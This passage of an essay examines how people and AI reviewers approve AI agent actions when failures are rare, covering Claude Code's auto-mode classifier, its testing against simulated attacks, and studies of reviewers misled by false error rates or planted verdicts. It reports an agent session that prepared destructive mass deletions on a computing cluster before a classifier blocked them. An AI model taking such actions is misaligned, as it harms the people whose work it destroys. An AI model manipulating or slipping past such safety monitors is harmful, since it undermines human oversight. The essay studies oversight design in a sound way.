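Badly designed prompts are another plausible cause. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely. Claude Code users also reject plans far more often than permission requests, so they are still interested in reviewing some things. Still, the Gusto example comes from a customer that Anthropic chose to feature.

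Anthropic changed its standards when it changed the default, but it had better evidence than a record of nothing going wrong. It tested the classifier with simulated attacks, including some from the AI safety company Apollo Research. After improvements, the classifier missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. NASA, by contrast, had no test data on how cold affected O-ring erosion when it launched Challenger.

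A safeguard can make warning signs easier to dismiss, as the backup O-ring did. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. This is good evidence that the classifier can work, but it also shows that the agent sometimes tries to do serious damage. A team that remembers only that the classifier worked may give the agent more access than the classifier can make safe.

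Researchers could follow the same users over time to find out why they write broad rules. If users mostly write these rules after a burst of repetitive prompts, the prompts are probably the cause. If they write them mainly for projects with backups and no live data, they are probably delegating sensibly. The clearest sign of normalization would be a team that relaxes its own written policy after a series of harmless mistakes, without finding out what caused them.

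## Do AI models that review plans show the same gap?

Some AI models underweight rare events they have learned about from experience, but the clearest evidence comes from small, outdated models. Leading reasoning models from 2025 made similar choices whether they read the odds or a list of past outcomes. No published experiment appears to have given an AI reviewer both a long record of successful plans and a small stated risk, so nobody knows whether such a record would make it more lenient.

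The question matters because AI models now make some of the decisions that people used to make. For example, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

### What the reviewer knows about earlier plans

A person who has approved 200 plans brings that experience to the next one. A language model usually starts a review with only its training and the text in its prompt, so the designer decides what experience of earlier plans it has. The prompt might include a full log of those plans, a short summary, or nothing about them.

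Past successes can't sway a model that has no record of them, but that model also can't notice when an agent starts to fail more often. A full log contains that evidence, though the model may weigh its entries unequally. A summary turns experience into a description, and its writer decides what to leave out. For example, "200 plans, no serious failures" could omit many near misses.

Auto mode shows how much the designer controls. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, the version announced in March 2026 withheld Claude's own text and the results of its actions from the classifier, so that hostile content in a file or web page could not manipulate the classifier directly. The classifier therefore had little direct evidence of whether earlier actions had succeeded, which may be one reason its blocking rate did not fall during long sessions.

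Anthropic also lets some actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, skip the classifier. Dangerous actions should therefore be more common among the actions the classifier reviews than among all the agent's actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Repeated choices with feedback

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) gave two inexpensive 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the kind of task that psychologists give people. The models chose 100 times between two options without knowing the odds, and received the results of both options after each choice. In one version, the results accumulated in the conversation, while in the other, each new prompt also listed all the past results. The researchers ran each model 40 times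 on each version of four such tasks, and 110 people each did one of the four.

Two of the tasks had a rare outcome. The table shows how often the models and people took the gamble instead of a sure payoff of zero.

| The gamble | GPT-4o mini, conversation | GPT-4o mini, full record | Gemini 1.5 Flash, conversation | Gemini 1.5 Flash, full record | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of winning 1, 10% chance of losing 10 | 82% | 90% | 85% | 74% | 71% |
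| 90% chance of losing 1, 10% chance of winning 10 | 49% | 33% | 14% | 16% | 28% |

The first gamble loses 0.1 points per round on average, and the second gains 0.1. Both models usually took the first and avoided the second, as people did, although GPT-4o mini was almost evenly split in one case. These choices are consistent with underweighting the rare outcome. But the study didn't give the models or the people the odds, so it did not measure the description-experience gap.

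The models seemed to learn very differently from people. Right after a 10-point loss, they seldom took the gamble, but one round later they chose almost as if the loss had never happened. People instead showed the wavy recency effect. Across all four tasks, the rule "pick the option that had the best result in the previous round" matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, compared with 67% of people's.

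A reviewer that learned this way would be strict with the first plan after a failure and lenient with the one after it. A full log would not necessarily help, because GPT-4o mini took the losing gamble slightly more often when it had the full record. However, the models had to answer with a single character, so they could not write out a calculation.

Other research from this period also found that models misweight rare events, but not always in the same way. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, cite earlier findings that models, like people, overweight rare events from description and underweight them from experience. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models in one gambling task treated unlikely events as less likely than they were, more so than people did.

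### Odds compared with a list of outcomes

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) is a more recent study that is closer to the situation of a reviewer with a log. In it, 20 models and 360 people chose between pairs of gambles after reading either the payoffs and probabilities or a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option. They did not choose repeatedly or get feedback, so the researchers call the difference in choices between the two formats a description-history gap.

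The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which are trained in mathematical reasoning, mostly chose the option with the higher expected value. Among the leading models, their choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with a rule that always picks that option. For conversational models, the correlation was below 0.5. Comparisons between related open models, whose weights anyone can download, suggest that the mathematical training largely explains the difference.

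The gap was modest for the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though somewhat larger for Gemini. It was large for the leading conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. But nearly all the open reasoning models also had a large gap, so a company can't assume that a model will treat a log and a stated probability alike just because it is labeled a "thinking" model.

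Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices. One of its parameters measures how consistently a model picks the option it values more. For gambles with gains, histories reduced this parameter at least tenfold in all four leading conversational models. The largest reduction among the three leading reasoning models was less than sixfold, and in one of them the parameter increased.

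In the main analysis, none of the seven leading conversational models gave small probabilities too little weight after reading histories. An alternative analysis suggested that some did, including DeepSeek-Chat, and Ge and colleagues advise caution about the exact parameters. The evidence is stronger that conversational models used histories less consistently than stated odds.

Longer histories brought the leading conversational models closer to choosing by expected value, but made less difference to the leading reasoning models. Part of the improvement may come from longer histories reflecting the true odds more closely. One problem offered a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4, with expected values of 0.7 and 0.8. If the two histories are independent, the first option will have the higher average in about 41% of pairs with 20 outcomes each, and in about a third of pairs with 100 each.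 In those pairs, a model that averaged the payoffs perfectly would pick the option with the lower expected value.

A log of successes might mislead even an AI reviewer that is good at arithmetic. If failures are rare, the log may not contain any, and a reviewer that only averaged the log would put the risk at zero. To make a good decision, the reviewer also has to use the stated risk and the evidence behind it.

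### An AI reviewer with a stated error rate

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested how a stated error rate affects an AI reviewer that has no history of approvals. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs drafted by a smaller model. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. Lijo controlled the error rate by planting one wrong figure in a chosen share of the drafts.

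The reviewer could look up one line of a company's financial statement at a time, and software counted the lookups to measure effort. Checking the whole brief took nine lookups. The prompt set the time lost at 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours, or 600 minutes, per missed error. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile when the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

Lijo's theory predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate. If a reviewer searches steadily and chooses the best time to stop, the time it spends is:

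V = κ × ln(q / q₀)

Here q is the error rate, q₀ is the rate below which checking isn't worthwhile, and κ is the average time needed to find an error that is present. Every tenfold increase in the error rate should add the same amount of checking.

Across 120 reviews in which the prompt gave the true error rate, average effort did increase, but the reviewer used either no lookups or all nine in 96% of them. At a stated rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews. It checked everything in 54% of reviews at 5%, and in all reviews at 10% or more. The reviewer was apparently comparing the costs in its prompt, since it wrote out that comparison in many of the reviews at 2%.

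A partial check would have been slightly better at the lower rates. With only one lookup, the reviewer caught 32% of planted errors. At a 5% error rate, that check takes 3 minutes and saves an average of 9.6 minutes (0.05 × 0.32 × 600).

The theory also predicts that a reviewer that trusts a draft too much will work faster and miss more. Lijo found both effects after planting errors in 30% of 40 drafts and telling the reviewer either the true rate or a false rate of 3%. When given the true rate, the reviewer did some checking in every review and missed no errors. When given the false rate, it checked nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The reduced checking saved about 21 minutes per brief but lost an average of 135 minutes to missed errors.

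The reviewer was not underweighting the 3% risk. Given the false information, skipping a full check was reasonable because, at that rate, the check would have saved too little to justify doing it. The problem was that the reviewer usually didn't look up a line that would expose the wrong figure. Across the relevant tests, it corrected the figure all 20 times that it did.

Instructing the model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it labeled the 3% figure unverified but checked nothing. Wrong figures still got through in 17.5% of briefs.

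A third prediction, that the share of missed errors stays the same as drafts get worse, remains largely untested. When the stated rate was true and at least 10%, no errors got through, so there were no misses to compare. The 2% rate had no planted errors and the 5% rate had only one, so the experiment can't show whether AI reviewers have a low-prevalence effect.

### Earlier verdicts and lessons

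A log or summary may also include someone's opinion of earlier work, which can influence a reviewer even after it has checked the evidence. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave AI judges tools to inspect an agent's work, then added a note that falsely reported a domain expert's verdict on it. With the note, judges reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had gotten right without it. In about 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge checked the work and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note.

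This result may differ from Lijo's because Lijo's prompt gave the reviewer a general error rate, while Brown and colleagues' prompts gave the judges an expert's verdict on the exact work they were reviewing. On four of the five datasets, false notes about failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes about success did, so a misleading history could make a reviewer too strict as well as too lenient.

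Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found that low scores from an earlier review lowered the average scores given by seven of eight models. The texts had not changed, and the earlier scores were random. Those scores were all below the passing mark, however, so the experiment doesn't show that a record of approvals would make a reviewer more lenient.

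Models can also give too much weight to a single failure. In *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), 11 models chose between two tools after seeing a log that showed one was more reliable. In some cases, the better tool had just failed by chance and the model had written a lesson about it. When a new session received that lesson along with the log, it chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it received an irrelevant note instead. Lessons from a lucky success with the worse tool made almost no difference.

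This resembles the hot-stove effect, except that the log still contained the evidence in favor of the better tool. Some of the switching may have been reasonable, because a recent failure can indicate a continuing fault. The effect was about 18 percentage points when a continuing fault was possible and 4 points when the log ruled this out. The effect also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched to the worse tool after such a failure.

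Models may also stop collecting evidence too soon. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models chose which of two AI agents to delegate to in each of 50 rounds. They tended to settle on one agent within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. An AI system that assigns work this way could gather a long record on one agent and learn almost nothing about the other.

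### Testing a reviewer in use

A company can't use these studies to predict how its own reviewer will respond to a long run of successes. The rare outcomes in the experiments by Horowitz and Plonsky and by Ge and colleagues had probabilities of 10% or more, far above the risks that matter most to repeat approvers. Lijo tested only one model, with the consequences of mistakes written into its prompt. A deployed classifier may have different instructions or special training, and the consequences of its mistakes may be much less clear.

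Researchers could test this more easily with AI models than with people, because they can give a model the same plan many times and change only the record shown with it. Suppose every prompt includes the costs from the earlier example and a 0.5% risk of failure, based on 10 failures in 2,000 trials. Some prompts include no log, and others include a log of 200 successful plans, which is too little evidence to justify skipping the check. If the model checks less often when it sees the log, it is giving the stated risk too little weight.

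Researchers could test whether the form of the record matters by replacing the log with the sentence "the last 200 plans succeeded", which gives the same evidence about the failure rate.

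## What helps people who approve often to take rare failures into account?

The most dependable remedies rely less on the approver's attention. Software can screen routine actions, people can confirm only the actions that are hard to undo, and backups can limit the damage from failures. Other remedies are meant to make approvers more careful by changing what they experience, such as by planting test failures, or what they read, such as by improving warnings. Researchers have tested screening and selective confirmation on AI agents' actions, but most of the evidence for the other remedies comes from gambles or from tasks such as searching for letters on a screen.

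### Planted test failures

A planted failure is a dangerous plan or action that an employer adds to an approver's work to see whether they catch it. Airports already do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require in baggage screening. It adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, and tells screeners who spot it that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training.

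Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L shapes. They did 250 real trials without feedback, and 10% of these contained a T. When the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, students found more of the Ts in the real trials. The benefit was about the same whether the extra trials came in one burst or at random points throughout.

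In a later experiment, 32 students searched for either a T or an O. They found 68.0% of the real targets when the researchers planted no extra targets and 75.6% when they did, and false alarms did not increase significantly. Eye tracking suggested that students found more because they looked sooner at shapes resembling the letter the researchers planted most often, although they looked at about as many items in both conditions. The share of targets they missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%.

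This benefit depends on which targets are planted. When every planted target was the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other letter. An approver who practices on planted file deletions may therefore get no better at noticing an agent about to email customer records to a stranger.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven ways to improve searches for rare targets. Only short periods of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

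Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, which is also the main danger of using them. Suppose an approver reviews 1,000 real plans, 5 of which would fail, and the employer adds 50 planted failures. The approver will see 55 failures in 1,050 plans, or 5.2%, about ten times the true rate of 0.5%. In the earlier example, where a check uses 1 unit and a failure loses 400, checking is worthwhile at either rate, so the false impression does no harm. If a failure lost only 100 units, checking would not be worthwhile at the true rate, but an approver who relied on experience would check everything.

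People can become too cautious. Caruso and colleagues cite a mammogram-screening experiment in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer. Telling approvers the true rate alongside their test results would be more honest, but it might remove any benefit that comes from a false impression of that rate.

An employer could avoid this problem by penalizing approvers for missing planted failures. If the penalty is 20 units, skipping a check costs the approver about 1 extra unit on average (50/1,050 × 20), whatever they believe about real failures. This would also reduce the pay needed to keep approvers vigilant. In the earlier payment model, getting a worker to catch half of all errors takes 100 units per correct answer when 0.5% of plans contain an error, but only about 10 when 5.2% do.

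Approvers may also stop believing in the real dangers. If there are 50 planted failures for every 5 real ones, someone who assumes that a failure they spot is a test will be right ten times out of eleven. Approvers should therefore respond to planted and real failures in the same way, and the employer should wait until they have responded before revealing that a failure was a test.

Nobody appears to have tested whether planted failures make people more careful with AI actions. Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each tester's session, but only to measure how many testers would block it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, proposes that a reviewer who misses a planted error should take a break, switch tasks or retrain. It also warns that testing reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the results to judge performance, and that a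 measure may stop being useful once people have a reason to game it.

The students in Becker and colleagues' study also had to search every display, whereas someone approving AI plans can choose not to look. The results show that planted failures can help people notice a rare danger, but not that they make people more willing to check for one.

### Small, frequent consequences

People fear a rare, severe penalty more when they read about it than when they face the risk repeatedly. Erev illustrates this with a choice Kahneman and Tversky described to participants in 1979, between losing 5 for sure and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Only 20% took the gamble, which suggests that fining one violation in a thousand 5,000 would deter people who read about the fine better than fining every violation 5. But participants who received feedback soon came to prefer a 5% chance of losing 20 over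 a sure loss of 1. People who repeatedly break a rule may therefore respond more to small fines that they actually pay. Erev has since written with Hreib and Teodorescu about the potential of what they call gentle rule enforcement.

An approver who skips a check takes a 0.5% chance of losing 400 units, and people learn from experience to discount rare losses like this. An employer could instead charge the approver 2 units for every unchecked plan and put the money into a fund that covers the failures. The fund would break even on average, because 0.5% of 400 is 2. The approver would then be choosing between a charge of 2 and a check that costs 1, so checking would be the better choice every time, however many past plans the approver recalled.

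The charge has to come often. If the employer audited one unchecked plan in ten and charged 20 units, the average charge would be the same, but 90% of skipped checks would bring no charge. An approver who recalled ten skipped checks at random would have about a 35% chance of recalling none that brought a charge.

A charge can also push people toward a worse option. In the three-button experiment described earlier, a larger penalty on one risky button led many people to switch to a more dangerous one. Approvers who are charged for skipping a check might turn off permission prompts altogether if doing so is free. The employer also needs to know whether a check took place, but an approver can scroll to the end of a plan and approve it without reading it. No study in the earlier sections tested such charges on people who supervise AI agents.

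### Stating the risk over many approvals

Warning people about a risk before their first approval takes almost no effort, and a warning may have less effect once they have a habit of approving. But even people whom Barron and colleagues warned at the start took the risk in about half of their later choices, so the content of a warning may matter as well as its timing.

Most warnings give the risk of a single action. An approver makes the same decision many times, and the chance of at least one failure in n approvals is:

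1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each approval has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 approvals is 63%. At a 0.5% chance of failure per plan, it takes about 200 plans to reach 63%. A warning to the approver could therefore read, "If you skip the check on your next 200 plans, there is a 63% chance at least one will fail. Checking all of them costs 200 units, and skipping all of them costs 400 on average."

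This describes the same risk as the 0.5% figure, but the failure is now the most likely result, so people who tend to disregard rare events have less reason to disregard it.

How approvers will respond to the 63% figure is uncertain. Some may read it as the risk of the next plan, find that absurd after a few successes, and stop believing the warning. Others may conclude that a failure is coming whatever they do. The figure is correct only if every plan carries the same risk and the 0.5% estimate is well supported. If both are true, 200 successes make a later failure neither less nor more likely, and the chance of at least one failure in the next 200 unchecked plans is still 63%.

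### Simulated experience

A training program can show people many random draws from the stated risk instead of giving them a number. This might correct for a lucky record. For example, if the stated risk is 0.5%, someone who has seen 100 real plans succeed could watch 1,000 simulated ones and see about five fail.

However, simulating one plan at a time could make people less careful than reading the failure rate would. In Barron and Ursino's experiment, students who drew every ball from a box, and so saw the exact odds, still gave the rare prize less weight than students who read the odds. People who choose by recalling only a few outcomes would also usually recall no failures from such a simulation.

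A better simulation would make each draw represent 200 plans. The trainee would see the total cost of skipping all 200 checks next to the 200 units that checking would have cost. About 37% of draws would show no failures, 37% would show one, and 26% would show two or more, so skipping would cost more than checking in 63% of draws. Even a trainee who remembered only a few draws, or who picked whichever option usually did better, would tend to favor checking.

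What people learn from the simulation depends on how long a period each draw covers. If each draw covered fewer than 139 plans, most draws would contain no failure, and people would learn to skip. Nobody appears to have tried either version on people who approve AI plans.

### Pairing two reviewers

An employer could also pair someone who knows an agent's record with someone who has only read about the risk. *When Experience Meets Description* (Management Science, 2017) tested this idea in experiments with gambles. In each two-person team, one member learned about an option from a description and the other from experience. The members made concessions to each other, which reduced both the overweighting and the underweighting of rare events. The teams' decisions were closer to the normative standard than those of individuals.

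Suppose an experienced approver acts as if the 0.5% risk were 0.1%, and a new colleague acts as if it were 1%. If they average the two figures, they will act on 0.55% and check the plan, since checking is worthwhile above 0.25%. They will skip the check only if they give the experienced approver's figure more than five-sixths of the weight.

The teams in the experiments gave experience more influence when it was more reliable, which is usually sensible. But 200 straight successes may seem like very reliable evidence when they are not, because an agent with a 0.5% failure rate has a 37% chance of producing such a run.

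A second reviewer also costs money. Checking a plan in the example saves only 1 unit on average after the cost of the check, so a conversation about every plan would soon cost more than it saved. The pair would do better to meet occasionally and decide which kinds of plan need a check. The new colleague's advantage is temporary, because after a few months of successes both reviewers will have the same experience. An employer would have to keep bringing in people who had not seen the record. The experiments used gambles, so whether pairs would help with AI plans remains untested.

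### When should an agent stop and ask?

Asking people about fewer actions leaves them more time for each one, but someone has to decide which actions to ask about. In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat this as a scheduling problem. Users waste time if they check often and nothing is wrong, or if they wait until the end and find that an early mistake has spoiled every later step.

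Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise AI agents. People usually confirmed whether the result was right, looked through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. The model adds up the time for each part. If every step has the same chance p of being right and takes the same time, the expected time from the last confirmed step i, with the next check after step j, is:

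T(i, j) = C + pʲ⁻ⁱ T*(j) + Σ pᵐ⁻ⁱ⁻¹(1 − p) × [(m − i)D + F + (j − m + 1)R + T*(m − 1)]

C is the time to confirm a result, D the time to inspect one step, F the time to explain the correction, and R the time to redo one step. T* is the expected time for the rest of the task if all later checks come at the best points. The sum covers every step m at which the first error might have occurred. A program works backward from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest total.

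In the experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. When they checked on the model's schedule, they took an average of 229 seconds per task, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. The schedule saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, but the extra checks made people slightly slower when it came late. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the model's schedule.

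These agents failed often. Six of each person's seven tasks contained an error, and in the model each step had an 87.5% to 93% chance of being right. When failures are rare, the same reasoning gives a very different schedule, because a halfway check saves much less time. The shopping task had eight steps, each taking 20 seconds to redo. There was a 41% chance of an error in the first four steps, and catching it halfway saved at least 80 seconds of repeated work. A halfway check therefore saved about 33 seconds on average, before subtracting the time spent checking. In a ten-step plan with a 0.5% chance of failure, it would save about a quarter of a second.

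Under a model that counts only time, agents would therefore stop asking for approval as they improved, and a rare deletion would go through before anyone looked. Zhou and colleagues recognize this limit and suggest adding factors such as money and risk to the model. They also suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

### Confirming only what cannot be undone

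Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts show whether an action can be reversed and how, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when it can't. An employer could go further and require confirmation only for irreversible actions. This would eliminate most prompts, since only 0.8% of the roughly one million agent actions in the sample described earlier appeared irreversible.

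Asking people to approve only irreversible actions would also make the remaining prompts more worth reading. Suppose 1 action in 2,000 would cause a serious failure, and all of these are among the 0.8% that people can't undo. An approver who reviews every action would see a dangerous one about once in 2,000 prompts, while one who reviews only the irreversible actions would see one about once in 16. The low-prevalence effect should then be weaker, because dangerous actions would make up a larger share of the prompts.

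Yan's experiment gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. In one group, an AI model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and asked the participant about the other 10, which included all 7 that went beyond the user's request. Unrequested actions made up 70% of this group's prompts, compared with 39% for the group that reviewed all 18 actions. Yet this group approved a slightly larger share of the unrequested actions than the other group, so there is no sign that concentrating the questionable requests made people stricter. People may have wanted some of these actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in both groups approved.

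Firm rules worked better when people used them. Participants who wrote their own rules chose "never" for only 16 of 140, but those 16 blocked 31 unrequested actions without anyone having to pay attention. Similarly, Anthropic says the classifier in its auto mode should never approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords outside the company, and that organizations can add their own prohibitions. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

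An employer can also make failures easier to reverse. If a backup cuts the loss per failure from 400 units to 100, skipping a check loses only 0.5 units on average. A check that uses 1 unit is then no longer worthwhile, so the approver can ignore the risk without making a mistake.

### Screening before a person looks

An automated screener can review every action and interrupt people only when something looks wrong. Anthropic's classifier stopped 89% of dangerous commands. If a screener stopped the same share of failures in the 0.5% example, the risk would fall to 0.055%, or about 1 in 1,800, and the average loss per plan would fall from 2 units to 0.22. A further check by a person would then be worthwhile only if a failure caused a loss of more than about 1,800 units.

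Even then, the person would have to notice what the screener missed. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, and testers blocked only 6 of those, or about 5%. A reviewer who did no better would add little. People might do better if the screener flagged uncertain cases, or if they had more at stake than the testers did.

Screeners have their own problems. A false error rate or an earlier verdict can mislead an AI reviewer, and one weakness in a widely used classifier would affect all its users. Anthropic made its classifier better at catching simulated attacks mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic also now shows the classifier whether a command would discard unsaved work, so the decision can take that loss into account.

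### Do fewer prompts leave people out of practice?

Approvers who are asked less often may not be ready when an important question comes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies it to AI agents: the more an agent does by itself, the less its supervisor practices the work, and the harder it becomes to step in when something unusual happens.

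Approving 50 harmless commands is mostly practice at approving, which weakens the assumption behind the objection, that answering many prompts keeps people in practice. Among Anthropic's testers, the people who had answered the most prompts did worst, so the extra prompts did not prevent the decline, whatever its cause.

Approvers may still lose skill, because judging whether a database command is safe requires knowing the database. Someone who no longer works with it will eventually be unable to answer even one well-chosen question. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, rotate between tasks, and write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Nobody has shown that these measures would keep approvers ready for a failure that occurs once in several hundred plans.

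### What the remedies would save over 1,000 plans

The table compares several arrangements for approving 1,000 plans. Each plan has a 0.5% chance of a failure that loses 400 units. The table assumes that a check costs 1 unit and always catches a failure. The first three rows also assume that the approver normally checks one plan in five, and that a better warning or planted failures would raise this to one in two. Those shares are only for illustration.

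| Arrangement | What it changes | Cost of checks | Average loss from failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approver checks one plan in five | Nothing | 200 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| A better warning leads to checks on half the plans | Description | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Fifty planted failures lead to checks on half the plans | Experience | 525 | 1,000 | 1,525 |
| A charge for skipping leads to checks on every plan | Experience | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
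| Backups cut the loss to 100, and nobody checks | Need for vigilance | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| A screener stops 89% of failures, and nobody checks | Need for vigilance | 0 | 220 | 220 |
| The approver checks only the 100 plans that change live data, which include all the failures | Need for vigilance on the other 900 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Even an approver who never skips a check has a higher total than any of the last three arrangements, because most of the checking effort goes into plans that were fine. The comparison leaves out the resources that backups and screeners require, and the harmless work that a screener blocks by mistake. The last row also depends on knowing which group the dangerous plans are in. If a tenth of them ended up in the unchecked group, the average loss would rise by 200 units and the total would be close to 300.

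An employer can test for that with planted failures too, by adding some to the plans that nobody reads and measuring how many get past the screener and the sorting. This doesn't require anyone to stay alert for them.
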